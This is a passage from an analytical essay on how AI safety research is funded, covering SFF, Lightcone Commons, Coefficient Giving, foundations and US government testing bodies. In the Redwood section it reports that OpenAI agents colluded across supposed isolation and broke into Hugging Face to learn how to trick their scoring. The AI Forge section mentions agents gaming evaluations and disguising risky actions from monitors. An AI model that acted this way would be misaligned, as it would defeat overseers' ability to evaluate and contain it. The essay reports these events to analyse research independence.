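| Ben | Project Z | 8 | $400,000 | 4 |

Ann directs the first $200,000 because the funder values her choices above Ben's up to that point, and the two then split the rest equally. Ann gives Project X $400,000 before giving Project Y anything, then divides her remaining $200,000 between X and Y. Ben gives Project Z $400,000. Z gets this money even if Ann thinks it is useless, whereas a committee that needed everyone's agreement would then have turned it down.

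In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, was recommended for $1.607 million. Of this, $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track, a specialised panel of three recommenders. The six people on the Main Track, who included the institute's president, Nate Soares, recommended only $46,000. Judges and applicants overlap in a field this small, but there is no sign in these figures that Soares steered money towards his own organisation.

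The process seems to support a wide range of work. The 2025 list includes AI policy groups, mathematical research, DNA security and a centre for AI journalism. Tallinn has published his priorities, which include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so researchers know what he cares about before they apply.

Like the princes, Tallinn lets people closer to the work do much of the judging. But he decides how much each recommender's opinion counts, whereas a prince could not control how much a mathematician's reputation counted across Europe. Tallinn could therefore reproduce the selection effect that Holman and Bruner found in medicine without overruling anyone, by giving more weight to recommenders whose honest views matched his own. Unlike a drug company, he has no product to protect, so his preferences need not lean towards playing down harm.

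The fund has also tried to make its grantees less dependent on him. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only when an organisation raises money from others. The pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, but an organisation that cannot find other donors receives less money.

### The 2026 round

In an early announcement of its 2026 programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the funder and expected to distribute $20–40 million across the year's rounds. Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, then joined the main round, making it the fund's first with two patrons. Manifund reports that the fund recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in that round, of which Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund had predicted $14–28 million for the round.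 The Freedom Track exceeded its estimate the most, with $31.22 million recommended against $2–4 million expected.

Applicants got more than they expected, but they waited a long time. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of that year's recommenders, complains that a project's plans can change in five months and that some projects need a year's money before they can start. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that the early grants exist for this reason and had paid out more than $8 million in April and May.

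The same recommender doubted that the curves always expressed what people believed. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them when challenged. A participant who thought he might be that colleague said the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. The recommender also thought he had not read any application in full, because they were so long. Even so, he guessed that the fund's decisions achieved over half of what a better system could do with the same budget.

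Mowshowitz (2026), who had been a recommender in four rounds, was more favourable overall in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, but he too described an overloaded process. The organisers asked for 30 hours of work, and he sometimes spent several times that. There were more than 200 applications, and he found it impossible to keep them all in mind. Spreading the judgement among several people helps less if each has to skim every application.

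A more serious dispute concerned who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp handles the grants and reserves the right not to facilitate any it thinks would do more harm than good. In 2026 it declined to facilitate some that recommenders wanted to fund. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it will not recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The recommender's post also describes confusing new rules meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy.

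The company also asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30–35 disputed proposals. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages wrongly told evaluators that this panel, which only gave advice, could veto grants. Nine organisations took part, and five have not agreed to be named. Three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received recommendations in the 2025 round. They know the field well, but they may also compete for money with the groups they assess. Only the company's staff and the funders can see what each organisation said.

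On 3 October, three days after the results came out, the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Manifund reports that the fund cited public statements by Wentworth that it considered "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received an early grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. The case shows that a recommendation does not guarantee a grant, and that a patron can withdraw for personal reasons even after a dozen people have helped choose the projects. It does not show that the fund punishes unwelcome results, because its stated objection was not to his research findings.

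### Several patrons on one platform

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, applies much of the same method to any number of funders. Funders rank projects, evaluators or both (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give at most $100,000 and the other at most $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. This reduces the free riding between the two dukes, because neither can easily wait for the other to pay the full cost.

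Funders and evaluators on the platform cannot block one another's grants, so an unpopular project needs only one willing funder. Habryka's team can decline to send a grant through its own legal entities, but the funder may then pay directly. Once funders approve the final list, they commit to paying within two months, and any who fail to do so can never take part again. This rule gives funders a reason not to change their minds, but it would not protect grantees if a donor went bankrupt.

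Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This gives them a reason to work hard, but also to recommend what rich people already like. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, while one whose views no funder shares earns nothing. Evaluators can publish their reasoning to everyone on the platform, which should make flattery easier to spot, though they may also restrict who sees it.

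Lightcone Commons also lets funders give trusted individuals a budget to spend immediately without further approval. The Future Fund used a similar practice, known as regranting. Young (2026), one of the platform's evaluators, suspects that the field may be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. He asks what the platform could do to avoid the earlier mistakes in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*

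Manifund reports that Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, and that by 1 November the platform's forecast had risen to about $45 million. The platform had not yet published a list of grants. At launch, the provisional list of funders included Tallinn, with $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. Researchers thus gained a second place to apply, with different evaluators and rules but the same two largest named patrons.

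The recommender who criticised the older fund also noted that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, is often happy for other donors to skip organisations it fully funds and support different ones. This makes the money go further but leaves each fully funded organisation with one funder instead of several. David's scholars got better terms because their patrons did not act together. Donors who coordinate well may waste less money but leave researchers with less bargaining power.

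## Foundations

A foundation can protect researchers from a donor's changing interests if its staff choose the grants. But a rich person can set up a legally separate foundation, chair its board and keep making all the decisions, so legal separation is weak evidence of independence. It matters more whether a living donor can overrule the staff. If so, researchers still depend partly on one person's opinions, as they would with a patron. Otherwise, they depend on the judgement of the staff and trustees.

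### Coefficient Giving's staff and donors

Coefficient Giving is hard to classify by this test. It has 217 employees, 43 of them on teams that deal with AI, and Manifund ranks it as by far the biggest funder of AI safety. It also gives to global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and biosecurity. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership became an independent organisation, Open Philanthropy, in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and took its present name in November 2025.

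Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, which leaves the couple's share at roughly four-fifths. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* mentions that the couple hope to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, so researchers can't expect Good Ventures to become a permanent endowment.

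Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes two organisations that employ most of the staff, one for research and one for grants. Moskovitz and Tuna also sit on both four-member boards, and Tuna chairs them. If every member has one vote, the other two members can't outvote the couple when they agree. At Good Ventures the couple have a majority, with two of the three board seats listed in its *Governance*.

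The staff recommend most grants to a separate body, such as Good Ventures or a charity that manages money for donors, which makes the final decision on funding. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that over 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approved were funded, and that most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. This figure may overstate the staff's freedom because it measures only the last stage. Staff have little reason to take a proposal that far if they know that the donors will not pay for its subject.

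### How the staff pick grants

In the early years, every grant needed the agreement of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director. In 2017, Open Philanthropy published a rule for how far the two would defer to the specialists who ran each programme. For at least 50% of the money a specialist gave out, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and accept the case for the grant. For at least 90%, they had to be able to imagine accepting it if they knew more. Up to 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, including ones both leaders thought were mistakes, subject to some basic checks.

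Today an investigator usually finds a promising person or organisation instead of waiting for an application. The investigator writes a short case for senior colleagues, then studies the proposal for one to three months, or four to six if it is complicated. This takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Managers then decide whether to approve the grant.

Coefficient Giving has recently sped up its AI grantmaking, which helps because AI models change quickly. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation with him.

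Quick approval also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Open Philanthropy defended having few decision-makers by arguing that an expert can act on knowledge that would take too long to explain to a large group. A committee that must understand every grant will tend to prefer those backed by easily checked evidence, which is scarce in a new field. The argument is persuasive if the expert is good, but it includes no way to check whether that is true.

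Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient's staff are also taking a larger part in deciding what researchers work on. They now look for founders to start organisations the staff think should exist, and in September they published a list of projects they want to fund. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had warned in his 2025 letter against assuming that funders have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Grantees have considerable freedom once the money arrives. By default they owe no formal written reports, and staff usually ask for news about every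 six months. But when a grant runs out, staff investigate again before renewing it.

Berger's favourite examples of success began with small, speculative grants. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. It now trains several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway, and Berger chose his examples from the best results of a decade of grants. Still, few other funders would have considered the project in 2019, because hardly any philanthropists took AI safety seriously then.

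### When the donors disagreed with the staff

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which together received less than 5% of its annual giving. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many subjects and wanted to concentrate on those they believed in more strongly. It added that it, not the staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

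The decision affected research on AI. For example, Berger (2024) wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that his staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds might deserve moral concern, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund this work. He added that staff would face a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of the donors' attention, and called relying so heavily on one funder a "structural risk".

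Moskovitz defended the decision in the comments. He felt responsible for what his money supported and could not know every grantee. He had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust the staff's judgement by default. Some grants also caused him stress and used up his attention and political influence, and he preferred to accept those burdens for work he was sure about. He was not convinced, for instance, that insect welfare was a better cause than the welfare of chickens or pigs, and wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over funding it.

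Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, objected that Good Ventures had ruled out particular methods, associations and conclusions, including some within AI safety, as well as reducing the number of subjects it funded. In his view, people who study a problem this complicated must be free to follow an argument to an embarrassing conclusion, and a funder should judge them by their effect on the risk. Moskovitz replied that researchers who wanted that much freedom should find donors who shared their outlook. He accepted Habryka's impression that his own decisions had a chilling effect on staff, said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

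Both men have a point. A donor has no duty to pay for work he dislikes, and if he refuses openly, other donors can at least see where the gaps are. But a researcher can't easily "find another donor" when one couple provides most of the money. The people best able to judge a subject may also avoid it if they expect the donors to be uncomfortable with it, so there is no application to reject and other donors don't see the gap.

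In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was now open to funding research on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. The donors had changed their position within about sixteen months, which is reassuring for the researchers but also shows how much depended on two people. Coefficient is still partly a patron, if the test is whether a living donor can overrule the staff. The staff have wide freedom to choose among grants, but the couple can close a whole subject. The dispute was about which subjects and people deserved money, not about suppressing a finding.

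### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

Foundation money supports Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory whose work includes AI control, meaning ways to limit the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient announced that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The two sums may overlap.

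In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the testing organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

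A finding like this has no obvious buyer. The investigators could afford to take no payment from OpenAI because others funded their organisations. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of who else would have funded them.

OpenAI still controlled the evidence, so the way the investigation was funded did not make it fully independent. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from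 the report. They stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

The short visit limited what they could check. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read the messages. Cotra said they did not think it had deceived them but could not confirm this. A larger grant might pay for more staff to check the agents' work by hand, but it could not make OpenAI extend the visit or invite them back.

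Two of the three investigators also had ties to Coefficient. Greenblatt works for an organisation it funds, though he took part under contract to METR, and Cotra worked for Coefficient until 2025. Coefficient sells no AI models and, according to Manifund, by default gives away any shares it gets by investing in AI companies, so it has little financial reason to play down a danger. But a foundation that has warned about AI for a decade might prefer researchers whose methods tend to find danger, which would reverse Holman and Bruner's selection effect. Someone with a different outlook should therefore be able to examine the same evidence.

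### Warren Weaver's fellows

Foundations relied on their staff's personal judgement to choose people long before Coefficient did. Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences for more than 20 years and coined the term "molecular biology". The science blog Nintil quotes his notes for new officers on how to choose young scientists for fellowships.

Weaver did not trust letters of recommendation. He said their writers hide their candidate's faults and exaggerate his or her strengths because they assume other candidates' supporters will do the same. Instead, he wanted officers to get to know many shrewd scientists well and talk with them constantly about younger ones, until the foundation's files held many overlapping opinions of each person. He also wanted officers to visit candidates in their laboratories, sit on stools and smoke with them, and ask about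 their work and families.

Weaver also advised against agonising over borderline cases. He wanted to fund only the excellent candidates, whereas other funders sorted theirs into the excellent, the hopeless and a middle group, and then wondered how much of the middle group to fund. He thought judging whether someone deserved a fellowship should be like judging whether an egg is fresh, and if an officer hesitated, the answer was no.

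Relying on a foundation officer's judgment suits a new subject, when there are few publications to count and a committee of established scientists may not see the subject's value. The officer must know the people in the field, and the foundation must be willing to act on the officer's opinion. But an officer with foolish ideas or prejudices would have the same power, and candidates might never learn why they were rejected. Even shrewd older scientists may also recommend people who resemble themselves.

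Weaver's own example shows how personal the judgement could become. He knew of a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on oak genetics, but who did not wash and swore so violently that most people would not work with him. The man had no students and no job. Weaver used him to explain why a foundation should consider character as well as intellect. A scientist nobody can work with will train no successors, but the study of oak genetics still lost its best expert. In safety research, a person may be difficult partly because he keeps telling colleagues that they are wrong.

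### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence for giving scientists long, flexible funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research. It supports chosen scientists for years at a time and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and more than 80% of investigators have their funding renewed. Those who lose it get two years of support while they look for other money. The institute's founder, Howard Hughes, died in 1976, so no living donor could overrule its staff during the period economists have studied.

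*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. NIH grants had defined goals and shorter review cycles than Hughes appointments, and the NIH was less forgiving of failure.

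The economists could not assign the appointments at random, so they adjusted the comparison in two ways. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the scientists Hughes appointed. They also compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Hughes investigators went from two to five highly cited papers every five years, while similar prize winners went from two to three. The estimated effect of the appointment would be the first group's gain of three minus the second group's gain of one, or two papers every five years.

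According to the passages Nintil quotes, the economists' preferred estimates were that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their least cited work from before the appointment. Their research also changed direction. They used newer combinations of subject keywords, changed keywords more after the appointment, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

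The extra flops are weaker evidence that the investigators were taking more risks than Azoulay and his colleagues suggested. They reasoned that a funder who merely picked brilliant people should not see more failures. But if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, flops remained about the same share of all papers. The investigators were publishing more of everything, with an especially large increase in their best work.

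The critique at Nintil argues that the main result looks too good to be true, mostly because the two groups were never very alike. Before the awards, Hughes investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers on average as the comparison group. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, a ratio only 16% higher. Career totals that include the early papers would hide part of any change, though. The economists also considered the method behind the 96% estimate more vulnerable to differences in how the groups were already developing. Their other method gave 43%, which is still a big effect.

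Hughes interviewed its candidates, and interviewers can notice things that citation data don't capture. The economists' statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who won an appointment. Nintil compares the problem to choosing investment managers. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others have been lucky, and the two groups look the same until the lucky ones start doing worse. If Hughes was good at spotting skilled scientists, their later success would look like an effect of its funding. The economists accept that they cannot rule out a version of this.

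In a study of a similar NIH programme, the Pioneer Award, experts rated the papers of 35 early winners much more highly than those of comparable scientists with ordinary grants. But each award cost about twice as much as an ordinary grant, and the same money in ordinary grants would have funded about twice as many papers and usually produced more citations in total. A funder of safety research who hopes for one decisive finding may still prefer the more expensive award, because a sound demonstration that a widely used method fails can be worth more than many minor papers.

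Nobody knows how well the approach would work on a larger scale. Hughes supports about 250 people chosen from the top of a very large profession, and Azoulay himself doubts that its results would carry over to a much bigger programme. Coefficient faces this problem now. A foundation that triples its spending in a year must find many more excellent people, give more to those it already supports, or start funding the middle group that Weaver wanted to avoid. Coefficient says that it still rejects good proposals and is mainly short of staff time, which suggests it has not yet run out of candidates it believes in.

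The study by Azoulay and his colleagues also measured citations rather than independence, so it did not test whether Hughes investigators were more willing to report unwelcome results. Seven years of secure funding probably does affect what scientists publish, since it lets them risk annoying colleagues.

### The malaria "cartel"

Even a foundation with excellent staff may cause problems if it funds too much of one field. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation spent $1.2 billion on malaria between 2000 and 2008, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*. Some of the money went to fighting the disease directly, and some to a network of laboratories working on new treatments.

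That February, journalists obtained a memo from Arata Kochi, the malaria chief at the World Health Organization (WHO), to its director general. Kochi complained that the Gates Foundation's money had left many of the world's leading malaria scientists "locked up in a 'cartel'". Because their funding was linked, he argued, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and independent opinions were becoming hard to get. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reports that he also accused the foundation of promoting its favoured research to influence the WHO's recommendations. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed and said the foundation had caused "stomach-churning group think".

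The foundation rejected the charge. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health work, said the foundation encouraged a great deal of outside review. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo expressed the view of one department and that the WHO had good relations with the foundation.

Yamada's answer does not fully address the complaint. Suppose a foundation funds 80 of the 100 people who understand a subject, and a journal picks three of the 100 at random to review a paper. About half the time, all three will be the foundation's grantees. Encouraging more review would not change this. Even if all three are honest, they share a funder, and perhaps the assumptions that led the funder to choose them.

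Kochi's evidence had weaknesses too. He feared that the foundation would displace the WHO in making policy, so he was defending his own organisation's authority as well as scientific independence. The published accounts of his memo don't identify any false finding that the scientists protected or true finding that they buried. They support the claim that the field had become dependent on one foundation, but not that this dependence had corrupted the field's results. A field might accept some loss of independence for $1.2 billion, particularly if the alternative was much less research on a disease that kills many people.

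A dominant foundation can't easily create a second funder to reduce a field's dependence on it. Habryka complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would bring new donors into AI safety. He blamed it for much of the field's reliance on one source of money. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's support would have helped, because a programme that depends on the same foundation is not a separate source of money. The commenter suggested that an endowment the foundation could never take back would be an exception.

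## Governments

With public funding, taxpayers provide the money, politicians vote on the amount, and officials or expert panels decide who gets it. A government can pay for a study that benefits everyone even if nobody profits from it. The five AI companies turned down a safety study that cost 80 because most of its benefit went to the public, but a government that counted the full benefit of 150 would fund it and leave the country 70 better off.

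American science has depended on public funding only since the Second World War. Before then, as Robert Conn told the National Academies, much of the money came from industrialists' fortunes, and federal support was small. Although Vannevar Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution, he wrote little about philanthropy in his plan for post-war science. He believed only the federal government could pay for research on the scale the war had shown to be necessary. Philanthropies then cut back as public funding grew.

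Private funding for AI safety is far larger than government funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 averaged more than $11 million a day, while the US government's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million a year.

### Three kinds of public agency

Public agencies fund research for different reasons. Some promote a technology, and their leaders succeed when people build and buy more of it. Others regulate the technology and can order a company to fix or withdraw a product. A third kind funds science at arm's length from politicians, who set the budget but leave scientists to propose the projects and other experts to judge them.

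Suppose a regulator, an agency that promotes the industry, and an arm's-length research funder could each pay for a test with a one in four chance of finding a fault that would delay a popular product by a year. For the regulator, finding the fault would be a success. The promoter would have to explain the delay to the industry it is meant to help, so it has a reason not to fund the test. The arm's-length funder has no stake in the result, but it might never receive the proposal, because a routine product test rarely builds a scientist's reputation.

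A regulator can do its own safety research, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for American cars. It crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. A manufacturer can't prevent these tests by refusing to help, because anyone can buy a car. An AI tester can also buy access to a released model, but needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased one or examine a model's inner workings.

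### The American testing centre

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Under President Joe Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that the centre would ensure commercial systems remained secure.

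The centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main arm's-length funder of American computer science, now describes its own work as "SI research" in NSF's *Super Intelligence*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say "AI", although Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so the new name is a poor guide to what the centre tests.

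NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with adversaries' systems, which it checks for hidden malicious behaviour.

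Besides this testing, the centre must promote American technology. It must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of that technology by foreign governments, and work with NIST staff to ensure American dominance of international standards. If the centre found that an American model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, a foreign government could cite that finding as a reason to restrict the model. The centre's officials could honestly argue that the restriction was necessary, but they would have provided evidence for a rule that American companies would want them to oppose.

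Unlike a regulator, the centre cannot compel companies to cooperate, because its agreements with them are voluntary. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they did.

### Publication and political control

By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. Later in November, the centre's main page had one model assessment, of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

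If officials test ten models, find serious faults in two and publish nothing, the public knows no more than if they had tested none. Not publishing doesn't by itself show that anyone suppressed a finding. A small office that is losing staff may fall behind, and companies that share a model voluntarily may insist on confidentiality.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

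A president who takes an interest in a test can make a company take the result seriously, but can also suppress it. A private donor who dislikes a finding can usually only stop paying, but a government may employ the researchers, own the report and have the power to classify it. The risk of suppression is greater when the reporting line is informal, since outsiders can't easily tell who asked for a change.

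### A budget that nearly everyone calls too small

For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre had about $15 million that year, because it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

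A bill before the House of Representatives would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.

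| Annual funding for the American centre | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with that year's share of the loan | About $15 million |
| The House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

Few people seem to want the centre kept small. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The committee's chairman supported a higher figure, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might sincerely want a competent public tester and also prefer a voluntary one to a regulator.

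Despite approval from all these people, the centre's budget had not increased by November. One obstacle may be that its future is tied to other disputes. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider framework that would establish the centre in law but also override many state AI laws. A legislator who wants better testing might still vote against it to protect states' right to regulate.

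Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's. It also runs the Alignment Project, which pools public money with contributions from companies and philanthropies. British research also relies on industry for equipment. Manifund notes that the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At the company's own valuation, that is $50 million a year, or more than half the institute's budget.

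### Do government institutes lose their staff?

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving thinks government is a weak base for AI safety research. He told Smith in September 2026 that the AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He therefore thinks philanthropy should build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained.

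The turnover of directors at the American centre supports his claim. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. ABC News also mentions staff departures but does not give a number.

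These events do not show why people leave. Better pay could help keep staff who would otherwise leave for higher salaries, but it would not prevent political interference, such as the government firing a director within days. Hiring rules may matter too. Obernolte also proposed, and then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. More money would be of limited use to an office that had reached its legal limit on the staff it most needed.

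Private funders lose staff as well. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. More than three months later, Manifund found no named successor. Berger said in the same interview that the OpenAI Foundation had also hired away one of his colleagues. Funding in the field is growing so quickly that good staff will get offers wherever they work.

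Berger's claim is therefore plausible for the United States, but the evidence for it is mostly about directors. The claim is weaker for Britain, whose institute has a much larger budget and a different government. A fair test would compare the share of technical staff who leave each institute in a year with the share who leave similar non-profits.

### AI Forge

The US government also pays outsiders to do safety research. The NSF developed the AI Forge programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in close collaboration with the testing centre. The programme funds university teams working on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), AI control (which Redwood also studies) and resistance to deliberate attack.

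The case for the programme resembles Arrow's. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's research agenda, argues that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff, even when soldiers' lives may depend on solving them. The programme is meant to take the early risk and then make it worthwhile for companies to invest in the same research.

Several of the 15 research challenges in DARPA's agenda would matter well beyond the military. One is to develop tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, since agents can "game" an evaluation once they learn they are in one. Apollo Research met a similar difficulty with Claude 4.6. Another is to build secure sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA published the agenda in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

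The sandbox challenge is to check an agent that may not be trustworthy without making it uselessly slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, checking every action in advance would add more than five and a half hours. If only the riskiest 1% needed approval beforehand, the delay would fall to a little over three minutes, and a monitor could review the rest afterwards or check a sample. The researchers would then have to show that the system could recognise the riskiest 1%, even when an agent was trying to disguise those actions.

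Although the NSF helped create AI Forge, defence and intelligence agencies and AI companies helped choose the problems it funds research on. The programme's agenda drew on a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen of these agencies agreed on a list of challenges. In August, 11 of the 13 government sponsors on the programme's website were defence or intelligence bodies, and the others were the NSF and the testing centre. Universities can propose their own methods, but each proposal must address one of the listed challenges.

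A military buyer has a strong reason to find faults before relying on a system, so on this point its interests are closer to the public's than a seller's are. It has less reason to ask how a friendly chatbot affects a lonely teenager, or whether commanders should hand a particular decision to a machine. Even excellent research on how to make an agent follow orders may not address those questions.

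The companies' role in choosing the questions is harder to judge. They know their systems, and a test that can't run on a real model is of little use. But DARPA also invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI, the tools that others may use to check their products. Even if the companies paid nothing, Holman and Bruner's selection effect could arise if the agreed list favoured methods the companies were already comfortable with.

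AI Forge's rules give researchers more freedom over publication. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, a category American agencies use for research whose results scientists normally share openly. A military sponsor that wanted to keep a weakness secret would find this harder under AI Forge than in a classified project.

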